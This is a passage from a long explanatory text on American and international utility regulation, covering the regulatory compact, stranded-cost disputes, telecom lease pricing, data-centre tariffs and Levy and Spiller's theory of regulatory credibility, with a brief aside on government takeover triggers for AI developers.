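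In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a change of this kind was unconstitutional. Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power had joined a plan in 1967 to build seven nuclear units. The partners cancelled four of them in 1980, after the Arab oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island. Pennsylvania's commission found that the companies had acted prudently at every stage, and in January 1983 it let Duquesne recover the $35 million it had spent on the cancelled units over ten years, with no return on the unpaid balance. This was already a compromise, because at the 11.64 percent return the commission allowed on other assets, ten yearly payments of $3.5 million were worth only about $20 million at the start.

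About a month before the commission finished, the state legislature barred electric utilities from charging customers for plant until it was "used and useful". The law applied to pending cases, and Pennsylvania's highest court read it as forbidding even the ten-year recovery. The companies lost the whole sum, which they had spent before the law was passed.

The US Supreme Court upheld the result. Following *Hope*, it looked at the whole company and found that the cancelled plants amounted to 1.9 percent of Duquesne's rate base. Excluding them would lower its yearly revenue by 0.4 percent, and the companies had not shown that this would endanger their finances. The Court also refused to make the prudence test a constitutional requirement, reasoning that states should be free to choose a method that suits their circumstances. The one dissenting justice thought the Court should have waited for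 Pennsylvania to set the new rates.

The Court warned, however, that a state would raise "serious constitutional questions" if it switched arbitrarily between methods so that investors bore the losses on bad investments but never received the gains on good ones. It did not see such switching in Pennsylvania, whose system was still based mostly on historical cost. Three justices added that a court may have to count all prudent investment when it judges whether a company's total return is fair, even if the commission's formula leaves some of it out.

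According to a footnote in the opinion, Pennsylvania's commission presumably raised the allowed return to make up for the chance that some prudent spending would go unrecovered. The economists Lawrence Kolbe and William Tye had already focused on this point when Cudahy (1991) discussed it in *Shedding Light on Duquesne*. However, the footnote describes the milder practice of ten-year recovery. A premium for that risk would not have compensated for a law that took away the remaining payments fifteen years after the project began.

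### A contract that nobody signed

Meanwhile, economists had been asking why utilities needed commissions at all. In 1968 Harold Demsetz pointed out that a town with room for only one network could still auction the franchise to whichever company offered customers the lowest price. The idea goes back at least to Edwin Chadwick, who in 1859 wanted companies to bid a price per house for the right to supply all of London's water. Richard Posner recommended such auctions for cable television in 1972.

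*Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) summarizes the objections to franchise auctions that Victor Goldberg and Oliver Williamson raised in separate 1976 articles. An auction works well when only price matters, but customers also care about quality and reliability. The bigger problem arises once the winner has buried its cables. If the franchise is short, the town and the company soon have to bargain again, and either can exploit the other. If it is long, the parties cannot foresee changes in costs, technology and demand, and a court would struggle to enforce a contract that tried to cover everything.

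The practical answer is a long-term contract that settles how the parties will make later decisions but leaves many of those decisions open. Goldberg called this a constitution for the relationship. In *Regulation and Administered Contracts* (1976), he treated utility regulation as an implicit contract of this kind, made collectively and administered over time, with the rate case as the procedure for adjusting the price. Limits on entry, which economists usually dislike, may be worth having because customers who left for a newcomer would stop paying for the network built to serve them. Goldberg concluded that many of regulation's failings come from the difficulty of the industries it covers and would also appear under private contracts.

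Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, wanted economists to distinguish cases where some form of regulation is unavoidable from cases where bidding works reasonably well. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* describes a case of the second kind, in which London Underground tendered a thirty-year contract for its power network and avoided the problems that had spoiled a cable television franchise in Oakland, California. Economists had used the Oakland franchise to illustrate the case against bidding. But London Underground was a single large customer that could manage its own contract, which a city's households cannot do.

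Goldberg's theory explains the purpose of regulation, but a judge awarding damages needs to know who promised what. During the deregulation disputes of the 1990s, Sidak and Spulber argued that the compact is a real contract. If a state breaks it, they said, the company should receive enough to put it where it would have been had the state kept its word. Sceptics regard the compact as a metaphor. There is usually no single document recording the agreement, and it is unclear whether the company's counterparty is the public, the commission or the state. There is also no agreed clause on who pays when demand collapses. In the Supreme Court, the companies in *Duquesne* argued that Pennsylvania had taken their property without compensation, not that it had broken a contract.

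The sceptics are probably right that the compact is not a general contract, though a particular franchise or settlement may contain enforceable promises. Utilities still have much of the protection the compact describes, because courts protect a company's overall return as property whether or not a contract exists. Sidak and Spulber also make this property argument, and according to the *NYU Law Review*'s summary of their article, they expect damages to be the same under either theory.

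Lenders and shareholders enforce another part of the compact. The Court observed in *Bluefield* that investors look at a utility's recent earnings before setting their terms, and charge more when those earnings are low or irregular. In the example above, disallowing $10 million of plant saves customers $1.3 million in the first year. If investors react by demanding 1.5 percentage points more on the remaining $90 million, and the commission allows it, customers pay an extra $1.35 million, which more than cancels the saving. Pennsylvania's legislature partly reversed itself in 1985 by again letting the commission allow recovery of prudent spending on cancelled generating units, but the change came too late for Duquesne and Pennsylvania Power.

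This discipline depends on the commission passing the higher cost of capital on to customers, and commissions can refuse for years. Blackman and Zeckhauser calculate that the real return on new utility investment averaged less than 2 percent a year from 1974 to 1987, even though *Hope* was the law throughout. That period included large disallowances for nuclear plants.

### Safe company, risky project

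The constitutional floor applies to a company's rates as a whole. The Court will not examine each part of a rate case separately, because a generous allowance in one part can offset a mistake that hurts the company in another. A large utility can therefore lose its investment in a single project without its rates falling below the floor. Duquesne's $35 million loss was about 2 percent of its rate base of nearly $1.8 billion. For a company with a rate base of $100 million, the same loss would have been 35 percent, and the company would have had a much better chance of showing that its rates were confiscatory. The Court has never set a percentage at which a loss becomes too large.

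The constitutional floor also does not protect a company from market losses. Commissions set prices using estimates of future sales and costs. If customers buy less than expected, revenue falls short, and *Bluefield* gives the company no constitutional right to recover past losses through later rates. In *Hope*, the Court repeated that regulation does not guarantee a business any net revenue.

An investor financing a single power station can expect American courts to stop a commission from ruining the company that owns it. But whether the station earns back its cost depends on how the commission applies the prudence and used-and-useful tests after the money is spent, and on whether the legislature changes those tests.

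## Who pays for stranded assets

In the 1980s, American state commissions disallowed more than $19 billion of what electric utilities had spent on 37 generating units. Many nuclear plants had come in years late and far over budget, and demand had grown more slowly than the utilities had forecast. A commission that disallowed part of a plant's cost might have been applying the prudence test to managers who had wasted money, or it might have been engaging in hold-up, but it would blame the managers in its written order either way.

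### Punishment or hold-up

To tell these motives apart, Lyon and Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, looked at how other utilities in the same state react to a disallowance. Suppose a commission disallows $500 million of one company's plant. If the other companies blame mismanagement, they can keep investing as before, provided they trust their own managers. If they think the commission is taking advantage of the fact that the plant is already built, any of them could be next, and they should all invest less. An investment cut by the company that lost the money would prove little, because it has less to spend whatever the commission's motive was.

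Lyon and Mayo followed 132 utilities from 1970 to 1991, including many that never suffered a disallowance. When a commission penalised one company, the others in the state mostly kept investing, except those building nuclear plants of their own, which cut back. Lyon and Mayo concluded that there was little evidence of opportunism, economists' usual word for hold-up by a regulator.

If commissions were willing to deny recovery of any sunk investment, owners of coal plants and power lines should have worried too, so the pattern looks more like punishment of bad management. The nuclear exception is harder to interpret. Owners of half-built reactors may have concluded that commissions would refuse to pay for nuclear power however well the projects were managed. They may also have expected a fair review to find the same faults in their own projects.

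The test can also miss hold-up that companies already expected. If utilities already distrusted their commission, they would have learned nothing new from a disallowance, and their investment would have stayed low. Bouvard and Jullien's model predicts such a permanent shortfall. Utilities also had a legal duty to serve, which kept some investment going regardless. Many had spare capacity in the 1980s, so they had few new plants to cancel. Investment figures also cannot show whether a commission that found real mismanagement set the penalty too high because the plant was already built.

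### The bill for competition

In the 1990s utilities faced losses on plants that commissions had already approved. A new type of gas plant that reused its waste heat made cheap electricity on a much smaller scale than coal or nuclear stations, so many more companies could compete to generate it. In 1992 Congress let the federal regulator order utilities to carry rivals' power to wholesale customers, and several states planned to let factories and households choose their supplier. Prices would then depend on the cost of new supply, and any part of the old investment that they could not cover would become a stranded cost.

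*Electric Utilities* (Cohen 1998), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, collected estimates of total stranded costs nationwide. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory put them at $72–104 billion after tax, the consultancy Resource Data International at $122 billion and the ratings agency Moody's at $136 billion. Power stations made up only about a third of the consultancy's figure. Another third was costs that commissions had told utilities to collect from customers later, and most of the rest came from long-term contracts to buy power.

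Many of those contracts resulted from a 1978 federal law that required utilities to buy power from small producers, at up to the price the utility would have paid to get it elsewhere. Some states based that price on forecasts that oil would cost up to $100 a barrel, but by 1998 it cost less than $15. A utility stuck with such a contract deserved much more sympathy than one that had chosen to build a reactor.

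Sidak and Spulber argued that the Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, requires compensation when a state admits competitors but holds the utility to its old duties. They called this a deregulatory taking. Suppose a commission has made a utility charge businesses 20 so that rural households can pay 12. A newcomer with no rural customers offers the businesses 17, and they leave. The utility must still serve the households at 12, but it has lost the revenue that covered its loss on them. Sidak and Spulber would not have compensated a farmer who lost a price support, because the farmer had taken on no duty in exchange for it.

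Baumol and Sidak, in *Stranded Costs*, describe stranded costs as money that utilities spent to meet their duty to serve everyone in their territory. Part of the case for letting utilities recover these costs is that competition on unequal terms can waste resources. Suppose a utility can generate power for 4 but charges 7 because it must also collect 3 toward old investments. A newcomer that generates power for 5 wins the customer, even though its power costs more to make. If every customer pays the 3 as a separate charge for using the wires, whichever supplier they choose, the utility can charge 4 for power and undercut the newcomer.

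This argument holds only if the utility's price is stuck at 7. If the commission lets the utility charge 4.90, the utility keeps the customer and the cheaper plant keeps running, while shareholders absorb most of the old cost. Cohen reports that many economists expected compensation to have little effect on efficiency, as long as it did not depend on what the utility did next, and concludes that the dispute was mainly about fairness and politics. Investors may still demand more to finance later plants, and Cohen considers this risk a stronger reason to pay for contracts that regulators had required.

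### Had investors already been paid?

The economist Irwin Stelzer argued that investors should not be compensated because they had always known that regulators change their minds. He thought they had demanded a return that covered this risk, and that utility shares had often sold at prices that implied generous earnings. Investors had also had fair warning by the time of the 1980s disallowances.

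Sidak and Spulber answered that there was little evidence that commissions had allowed, or even considered, large increases in returns to cover the risk of competition. They also denied that the disallowances were a warning of competition, since stricter review of a monopoly's spending does not suggest that the commission is about to abolish the monopoly.

But the necessary premium may have been small. If investors saw a 1 percent chance each year of losing a third of their money, an extra third of a percentage point in annual return would have covered the expected loss. Disputes over a utility's cost of capital ordinarily involve larger differences than that, so past rate orders could hardly show whether investors had received the premium.

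Boyd (1996), in *The "Regulatory Compact" and Implicit Contracts*, notes that utilities often made customers sign up for a minimum period or pay a fee for leaving early. Utilities would have had little need for such clauses if the law already guaranteed that they would get their money back. Rose (1996), writing for the National Regulatory Research Institute, likewise found no entitlement to recover stranded costs in the regulatory compact.

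Boyd adds that airlines and trucking companies received no general compensation when the government deregulated them, though planes, unlike power stations, can move to other routes. Natural gas is a closer precedent. Pipeline companies had promised to pay for gas whether or not they took it, and federal regulators started from the presumption that customers and shareholders would split the resulting losses evenly.

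Boyd favors compensating utilities only in limited circumstances, and then only in part, because a company that expects full compensation has little reason to keep its losses down. Suppose a utility has agreed to buy power at 10 cents a unit from a producer whose costs are 7 cents, and the market price has fallen to 4. The utility could buy out the contract by paying the producer its profit of 3, buy the power elsewhere for 4, and spend 7 in total. If customers will cover the full 10 anyway, the utility may not bother. Some regulators therefore let shareholders keep part of the savings. According to Cohen, completed buyouts rose from 45 in March 1996 to 110 in July 1997.

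### A promise in writing

Sidak and Spulber traced the regulatory contract back to *Charles River Bridge* (1837). In 1785 Massachusetts had chartered a company to build a toll bridge between Boston and the opposite bank. It later chartered a second bridge close by, which was to become free within six years. The first company claimed that its charter implied a monopoly, but the Supreme Court refused to read one into it. Hovenkamp's *The Takings Clause and Improvident Regulatory Bargains* draws the opposite lesson from the case, that courts enforce only what the state has expressly promised. In 1865 the Court enforced a bridge charter in which New York had promised that nobody would build another bridge within two miles.

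Hovenkamp's argument is stronger. Utilities could seldom point to a promise to pay for their plants if the law ever let competitors in, which is a separate commitment from a licence that might have made a utility the only supplier in its territory.

*United States v. Winstar* (1996) concerned such a promise. In the 1980s hundreds of US savings and loan institutions, which lend mainly for house purchases, were failing, and the federal insurance fund could not afford to pay off all their depositors. Regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by promising that they could treat the shortfall they took on as an asset called goodwill, count it toward their legally required capital, and write it off over decades. In 1981 Glendale Federal took over a Florida institution whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. In 1989 Congress restricted this accounting treatment.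 Glendale fell short of its capital requirement and had to raise new money, and regulators seized the other two institutions in the case.

The Supreme Court ruled for the institutions, seven to two. The government had argued that only an unmistakable promise can limit Congress's power to change the law. Justice Souter, writing for four justices, replied that the contracts left Congress free to change the rules but made the government bear the cost if they changed. The regulators had set out the accounting terms in documents that formed part of the agreements, and Souter thought the institutions would have been mad to take on such losses without that protection.

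A regulatory promise is most likely to count as a contract when officials make it to a particular company in exchange for something and the documents show who bears the risk of a change in the law. Few utilities had such a promise. New Hampshire's largest utility was an exception, because the state had signed a rate agreement in 1989 as part of the company's rescue from bankruptcy. In 1997, the state's commission adopted a plan for competition that threatened the company's finances. The company sued, and a federal judge blocked the commission from applying the plan to it while the case continued.

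The same distinction would matter under a conditional takeover regime for AI developers. A later Congress can rewrite triggers that are only listed in a statute, but a developer would have a much stronger claim if the government had signed an agreement promising to pay for applying them early. That claim would probably be for money, though, and might take a long time to resolve. Glendale's case ended in 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the rules, with an award of about $381 million.

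### How the electricity dispute ended

Most utilities did not have to win the constitutional argument, because regulators and legislatures chose to compensate them. In Order 888, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (1996) opened transmission lines to competing wholesale suppliers and let utilities seek to recover their "legitimate, prudent and verifiable stranded costs". Cohen explains that the order covered towns and cooperatives that had relied on a utility for some or all of their power. A departing customer owed the revenue the utility had expected from it, minus what the utility could get for the same power on the open market.

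Suppose a town pays a utility $10 million a year for power that would sell for $6 million elsewhere, and the utility could reasonably have expected to serve the town for another five years. If the town leaves, the utility loses $4 million a year, which is worth about $16 million today at an 8 percent discount rate. If the town thinks the utility has undervalued the power, it can look for a buyer willing to pay more.

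A utility could claim stranded costs for the years after a contract expired if it could show that it had reason to expect a renewal. The federal regulator thus gave utilities more than their contracts did. But it limited this treatment to contracts signed by July 1994, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) reserves it for those with no exit fee or other clause on stranded costs. In later contracts, utilities had to include their own protection.

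The federal regulator estimated, in a figure Boyd cites, that only about 9 percent of stranded assets came under its authority. The states had to deal with the rest. Rhode Island added 2.8 cents to the price of every kilowatt-hour. Michigan charged customers who switched suppliers. Cohen thinks this charge could discourage switching and so delay the benefits of competition.

The largest settlement was in California, where three utilities claimed more than $28 billion. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, they had listed $73 billion of non-nuclear costs alone as eligible, before subtracting what the assets were still worth. A 1996 state law froze retail prices until March 2002 or until a utility had recovered its stranded costs, whichever came first. The California Budget Center explains that utilities could put the difference between the frozen price and the actual cost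 of supply toward their unprofitable assets. The law also authorised up to $10 billion of bonds to pay for a 10 percent price cut for households and small businesses. Customers would repay the bonds through their bills, so part of the cut was effectively a loan.

The freeze could work only while wholesale power was cheap. If the frozen price is 10 cents and delivery and other charges take 4, a wholesale price of 3 leaves 3 cents for the old investment. At a wholesale price of 15, the utility loses 9 cents on every unit it buys and resells. *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (Farmer, Zimmerman and Cohen, 2001) describes how the utilities came to make such losses. They had sold their fossil-fuel plants, and the state's plan discouraged them from signing long-term contracts, so they were buying nearly half their power at the day's market price.

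San Diego's utility recovered its stranded costs by July 1999 and began charging market prices, which by June 2000 were three times those of the previous summer. Voters objected, and in September the legislature froze San Diego's prices too. The other two utilities were still under the original freeze and sold power at a loss for months, because the law protected their past investment against low market prices but gave them no protection against high ones. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

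Some losses that states had arranged to cover never happened. Hovenkamp reports that utilities were selling supposedly stranded power stations for more than their book value, and that one group in Massachusetts sold for six times book value. Hovenkamp therefore wants the state to measure losses after they occur, while Sidak and Spulber want compensation based on the losses expected when competition begins. Waiting gives a more accurate figure, but the company must then trust the state for several more years, even though it is seeking compensation because the state has just changed its policy.

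### Telephone lines at the price of new ones

Telephone companies faced a similar threat from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which made them lease parts of their local networks, called unbundled network elements, to competitors. Sidak and Spulber wanted the lease price to follow the efficient component-pricing rule, which covers the cost of providing the line plus the profit the company gives up by not serving the customer itself. If a company sells telephone service for 18, and spends 5 on running the line and 3 on billing and marketing, it gives up a profit of 10 by leasing the line, so under this rule it should receive 15. A competitor gains by entering only if it can do the billing and marketing for less than 3.

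The rule also preserves anything already in the retail price of 18, including any monopoly profit and the cost of past mistakes. The Federal Communications Commission instead based the price on what an efficient company would spend to provide the same line with the best current technology. If that came to 11, the old company would get 4 less than under Sidak and Spulber's rule, and a competitor could enter even if its billing and marketing cost 5.

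William Baumol and Sidak had argued that electric utilities should recover their stranded costs, but in telephony Baumol took the other side. Baumol and Merrill (1997) held that lease prices should reflect only the costs a company would face from now on. In a second reply, Baumol and Merrill (1998) added that even if the state owed the telephone companies something, neither the Constitution nor the supposed contract required it to pay in advance. They also expected the costs shared by all services to be small in local telephony, so the companies would have less to lose.

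The Supreme Court upheld the pricing method in *Verizon Communications v. FCC* (2002). The telephone companies had tried to show the scale of their losses by comparing the $342 billion they had invested with a value of $180 billion under the new method. The Court replied that the $342 billion ignored depreciation, and that the companies' remaining investment was about $166 billion. It also followed the rule from the fair-return cases that judges look at the rates a company ends up with, and the companies had not challenged any particular rate as confiscatory.

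The Court saw none of the opportunistic switching between methods that it had warned against in *Duquesne*, and thought that attentive investors would have known for years that the old way of setting prices might end. Stelzer made a similar argument about electricity. Under the ruling, a regulator could stop basing prices on past investment as long as it did so openly and the resulting rates were not confiscatory. Sidak and Spulber thought investors were owed much more than that.

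### Coal plants and data centres

The question has since come up again with coal plants. A utility may still have hundreds of millions of dollars to recover on a plant that costs more to run than its replacement would. Closing it would save customers money, but a closed plant is no longer "used and useful", so the owner risks losing the rest of its investment. Unless the commission promises recovery, the utility has a good reason to keep the plant open.

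Many states now let a utility issue bonds for a plant's remaining cost and repay them from a charge on every customer's bill. If customers pay off $100 million over 20 years, the yearly payment is about $10.2 million at a utility's return of 8 percent and $8.0 million at a bond rate of 5 percent. The utility gets its money back at once but gives up the future profit. Lenders accept the lower rate because the state pledges by law not to interfere with the charge until the bonds are repaid, the kind of express promise that most utilities lacked in the 1990s. In July 2025 North Carolina's legislature allowed Duke Energy to finance all of an older coal plant's remaining cost this way, up from half. Customers still pay for a plant that no longer serves them, so anyone who thinks shareholders should bear some of the loss has reason to object.

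A utility may have to build lines, substations and power stations for a single data centre. If the owner cancels the project or uses much less power than it requested, other customers or the utility's shareholders bear the cost. Commissions have responded with tariffs that require a minimum payment. In July 2025 Ohio's commission ordered new data centres above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years including a four-year build-up. They must also show that they can afford this and pay a fee if they pull out.

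Data-centre companies objected that the tariff singled them out. After it took effect, the total capacity of projects seeking connection in AEP Ohio's territory fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. Some of the projects that dropped out may have moved to other states, but many were probably speculative, and other customers might have had to pay for lines built to serve them.

Virginia's commission approved a similar rule in November 2025 for Dominion Energy, whose territory has the world's largest cluster of data centres. From 2027, customers needing 25 megawatts or more must sign up for 14 years and pay for at least 85 percent of the delivery capacity and 60 percent of the generating capacity they have contracted for. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of powering its data centres. A tariff is more dependable because the utility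 can still enforce it if the company's plans change.

These contracts are shorter than the lives of the assets they pay for. A utility that spreads the cost of a gas-fired power station evenly over 30 years still has more than half left to recover after 14. If the data centre then closes and nobody else needs the power, the commission will again have to decide whether customers or shareholders pay for the rest.

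## Levy and Spiller's account of what makes regulation credible

A Virginia utility that builds a power station for a data centre is trusting future officials to treat it fairly when the 14-year contract ends. It has some reason to trust them, because American courts have reviewed utility rates for more than a century. The same tariff wouldn't reassure investors in a country where judges defer to ministers and each new government rewrites the law. Levy and Spiller found that very different regulatory procedures can attract investment as long as something stops officials from acting arbitrarily, though what can stop them depends on the country.

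### What a country starts with

Cherry's *An Institutional Perspective on Assessing Real Options Values in Telecommunications Cost Models* lists the five elements of Levy and Spiller's institutional endowment. The first is the legislature and executive, which determine how many people have to agree before a law changes. The second is the judiciary, particularly whether judges uphold contracts and property rights and will rule against the government. The third is informal norms, which restrain people without legal force, as when a minister could lawfully dismiss a regulator but would be ashamed to. The fourth is the balance among competing social interests, including their ideologies. The fifth is administrative capability, meaning whether the state employs people who can check a company's accounts and forecasts.

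These elements don't add up to a single score, and even one of them can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Spiller reports that Jamaican judges almost never overturned administrative decisions, because the governing party controlled parliament and could reverse the ruling with a new law. But the same courts enforced contracts and stopped Prime Minister Michael Manley from taking land without fair compensation. A Jamaican investor was therefore much safer with a contract than with a right to appeal a regulator's decisions.

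In the United States, the Constitution supplies much of the institutional endowment. It forbids uncompensated takings and divides power among branches that can block one another. Cherry points out that this division is inefficient by design. It slows new legislation, which protects investors who rely on existing laws.

### Why a good price formula is not enough

Levy and Spiller distinguish regulatory incentives from regulatory governance. Incentives are the rules on prices, entry, subsidies and interconnection (the terms on which one network connects to another). Governance consists of the mechanisms that limit a regulator's discretion and settle disputes about those limits. Economists had concentrated on incentives, especially price formulas that would encourage a monopoly to cut its costs. According to Spiller and Tommasi, one of the main lessons of Levy and Spiller's work is that such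 formulas have little effect, good or bad, until governance is in place.

The British price cap lets prices rise each year by inflation minus a fixed percentage, X, for several years, and a company that cuts its costs faster than this keeps the difference. This incentive depends on the regulator's promise not to lower the cap early. Managers have no reason to look for savings if they expect the regulator to lower the cap as soon as those savings appear in the accounts.

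The amounts at stake also differ greatly. In the earlier example, where each unit of equipment costs 100 and the break-even price is 18, a formula that cut running costs from 5 to 4 would save 1 a year. But a 10 percent yearly chance of losing the whole margin raises the price the company needs by 10.

Incentives matter more once a company is willing to invest. Galal and Nauriyal compared seven countries in *Regulating telecommunications in developing countries* and found that regulation worked best where, among other things, governments reduced the company's information advantage and used prices to encourage efficiency. Jamaica's 1988 telephone licence protected investment well but did little for efficiency. It guaranteed a return of 17.5 to 20 percent and did not let the government challenge the company's costs. Spiller thought this suited a country with a long waiting list for telephones,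 but might encourage waste once the shortage was over.

### Three restraints

Levy and Spiller conclude that private investment will last only if three restraints work together. The rules must limit what the regulator can decide, they must be hard to change, and some institution must enforce both limits.

French law on municipal water limits what officials can decide. Spiller and Tommasi explain that water charges must cover the cost of the service. Except in very small communities, a town cannot pay for a water deficit out of its general budget or move a water surplus into it. A mayor therefore cannot use the water company to fund other projects, or use taxes to hide the effect of an unrealistically low price.

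Bolivia used a company's licence to make regulation harder to change. Its presidents regulated utilities by decree, and any later decree could replace an earlier one. The licence of the private electricity company in La Paz therefore specified that the company would be regulated under a specific 1968 decree. A president could still issue a new electricity code, but it would not apply to this company. The protection lasted only as long as the licence, so it did not keep the company investing as the expiry date approached.

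To enforce its rules, Chile's electricity law sends rate disputes to arbitration and gives companies access to the courts if officials try to change the system without changing the law.

Having only one or two of these restraints may give an investor very little protection. A licence can fix the rate of return precisely, but if the ministry can alter the licence at will, regulation remains political, as Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Review and Appeal* points out. A licence that nobody may alter offers little more protection if no judge will hear the company's complaint.

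### Matching the rules to the country

Utility regulation has to balance stable rules against the freedom to respond to change. The World Bank's *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications* argues that a country's endowment limits how it can strike this balance, so only some countries can safely give regulators wide discretion. Three questions help show which arrangement fits a country.

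If no court will rule against the state, neither a statute nor a licence protects the investor, and Levy and Spiller conclude that public ownership may be the only feasible arrangement. Spiller describes it as the default, because private investors stay away and the government has to build the network itself. The results are often poor. If a government expects to lose office soon, it puts off projects that would mostly benefit its successors and prefers equipment that is cheap and quick to install. Bolivia's state electricity generator, for instance, had mostly been adding small gas turbines.

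A statute can bind the next government reasonably well where a president and two legislative chambers must all agree to repeal it. Where one party controls both the executive and parliament, a new majority can repeal any statute, so investors need a contract that requires the company's consent to any change. A sovereign parliament could override the contract too, but everyone else who has a contract with the state would see it break its word.

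Officials can be trusted with a flexible rule if they can judge costs and technology and others can hold them to account. Otherwise it is safer to write the price formula into the statute or licence and leave officials little discretion.

| Courts will rule against the state | Statutes can bind the next government | Administration is capable | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Public ownership |
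| Yes | Yes | Yes | Flexible regulation under a general statute |
| Yes | Yes | No | Detailed, rigid statute |
| Yes | No | Yes | Licence with a procedure for amending it |
| Yes | No | No | Detailed, rigid licence |

The best regulatory arrangement for a country may look flawed when judged apart from that country's institutions. Spiller and Sampson (1993), in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, concede that Jamaica's telephone rules seem inefficient in the abstract, but consider them a pragmatic response to the country's politics, courts and bureaucracy.

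### Bargains among politicians

Spiller and Tommasi wanted to explain why some countries can use flexible rules. They treat regulation as a bargain among politicians who take turns in office, as well as a bargain between the state and a company.

Suppose two parties agree to keep utility prices high enough to pay for investment, and the agreement brings each of them political support worth 10 a year. The party in office could get 15 this year by cutting prices, but the agreement would then collapse and leave each party with 8 a year. Breaking the agreement therefore gains the party 5 now and loses it 2 a year from next year onward. At a discount rate of 8 percent, that loss is equivalent to losing 25 today, so the party keeps the agreement. A party desperate to survive the next election might discount the future at 50 percent. It would then value the loss at only 4 and cut prices.

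Spiller and Tommasi give six conditions that help such bargains last. One is that breaking them brings only a small immediate gain. Another is that the same politicians expect to deal with one another for years, which is more likely if legislators serve several terms and if presidential and legislative elections fall at different times. Having few politicians with power over the decision also helps, because each additional one might break the agreement. Everyone must also be able to see a breach, which is harder where the executive can act alone.

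Credible regulation also needs outside enforcement, which can come from an independent court or a professional civil service. If one political party wants a price of 14 and the other wants 20, both may prefer a permanent regulator who favours 17 to a price that jumps after every election. Unlike a fixed rule, this regulator can also respond when costs change.

The remaining condition is that politicians bargain in a setting organised to make agreements easier to enforce. In the United States this is mainly Congress, whose members organised it to make its workings predictable and to protect their own interests. The setting need not be a legislature. During the long rule of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, the important bargaining took place in party committees and the cabinet, and interested groups took part.

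Where most of these conditions hold, regulation can be both stable and flexible. Elsewhere, politicians have to choose between rigid rules and rules that change with the government.

### American procedure and British licences

The United States and Britain both have strong courts and capable officials, but they protect utilities in different ways. Spiller and Tommasi trace this to the relationship between the executive and the legislature. American presidents seldom have full control over Congress, and its members worry that federal agencies will depart from what they voted for, so they regulate how agencies reach decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency has to announce a proposed rule and consider comments from those affected, and courts can review the result. This gives a company that dislikes a proposal time to complain to its allies in Congress. The political scientists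 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared this to a fire alarm, because legislators can wait for someone to raise it instead of constantly watching the agency.

A British government usually commands a majority in Parliament, so it has less need of procedural rules to control its officials, and a later government could repeal them anyway. Spiller noted that in the early 1990s the head of a British regulatory office could make a decision without giving notice or considering anyone's views. Companies relied for protection on their licences, which contained the price cap itself. To amend a licence, the regulator needed the consent of the company or, failing that, the support of a separate competition commission. The regulatory offices had no comparable protection, and a Labour government later merged the electricity and gas regulators over the electricity regulator's objection.

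Neither system is easy to copy. In 1966 Jamaica replaced its detailed licences with an American-style commission, but its judges did not review the commission's decisions as American judges would have. By the early 1970s the commission had kept prices so low that companies would no longer invest, and the government eventually took them over. The borrowed procedure was probably not the only cause, since American utilities also earned poor returns in the 1970s. Copying American licences would not have helped either, because they deal mostly with service areas and the power to acquire land.

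Spiller and Tommasi argue that judges have more freedom when political power is divided, because politicians then find it harder to overturn their rulings or punish them. They cite evidence that Argentina's Supreme Court was much more likely to rule against a provincial government than against the national one. The answers to the first two questions are therefore linked, since a government strong enough to repeal any statute may also face judges who are reluctant to rule against it.

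### Prediction or hindsight

Levy and Spiller compare only five countries, but their five elements of endowment allow 32 combinations even if each can only be strong or weak. A researcher who already knows which countries attracted investment can usually find some element to explain the result. The theory also says that a law is harder to repeal when more people have a veto, but that a political bargain is harder to keep when more people are involved. A country with many parties could therefore succeed or fail without contradicting the theory.

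Forecasts are better evidence. In 1992 Spiller warned that Jamaica's high guaranteed return and 25-year telephone monopoly might lead a later government to renegotiate the licence, and in 1999 one did. It was a good prediction, but he based it more on the generous terms than on Jamaica's institutions. He also criticised the weak safeguards in Argentina's telephone privatisation, but only after the government had broken its promise on prices. Twelve years later, Spiller and Tommasi wrote that Argentina's privatisation contracts had worked reasonably well until the devaluation of 2002, longer than his criticism suggested they would.

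Stirton and Lodge (2002), in *Embedding Regulatory Autonomy*, doubt that Jamaica's licences were ever as strong as Levy and Spiller believed. Cable & Wireless, the British company that ran the telephone system, claimed that the licences gave it a monopoly over all telecommunications. But the licences rested largely on an 1893 law whose definition of telephone service predated radio, and the company failed to keep competitors out through the courts. When Jamaica reformed the system, it relied mainly on a new statute and a regulatory agency, although Levy and Spiller's theory had favoured contracts.

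Stirton and Lodge argue that if an institutional endowment can change in about six years, it explains less than Levy and Spiller's theory requires. They are right that the theory is weaker as a forecast if its defenders have to say that Jamaica's institutions had improved since Levy and Spiller studied them. The renegotiation does less damage to the theory, because the licence still forced the government to bargain with Cable & Wireless, which is part of its purpose. The company accepted competition in three phases, promised 217,000 new lines and got firmer legal protection for some of its rights.

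Governments may also choose institutions for reasons that have little to do with their endowment. Gilardi (2005) found that European governments created independent regulators partly to make their promises credible, but also because they were imitating one another. In that imitation, the agencies' symbolic value mattered more than the work they did.

### Building credibility

Levy and Spiller found that governments can develop credibility even in unpromising conditions. Chile applied its new electricity rules to state-owned companies before selling them, so investors could see how the rules worked. It also spread ownership widely. Small shareholders held 62 percent of the electricity company Endesa and pension funds another 22 percent, so a minister who cut its profits would have been taking money from many voters. However, selling shares this way may bring the state less money.

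Spiller also observes that a brief period of political unity gives an otherwise unstable country an unusual chance to establish a lasting system, presumably because the divided governments that follow find it hard to agree on a repeal. Another way to make regulation credible is to move pricing decisions further from the voters who would gain from a price cut. The economic historian Werner Troesken argues that this was one purpose of the shift from city to state regulation of American utilities in the early 1900s.

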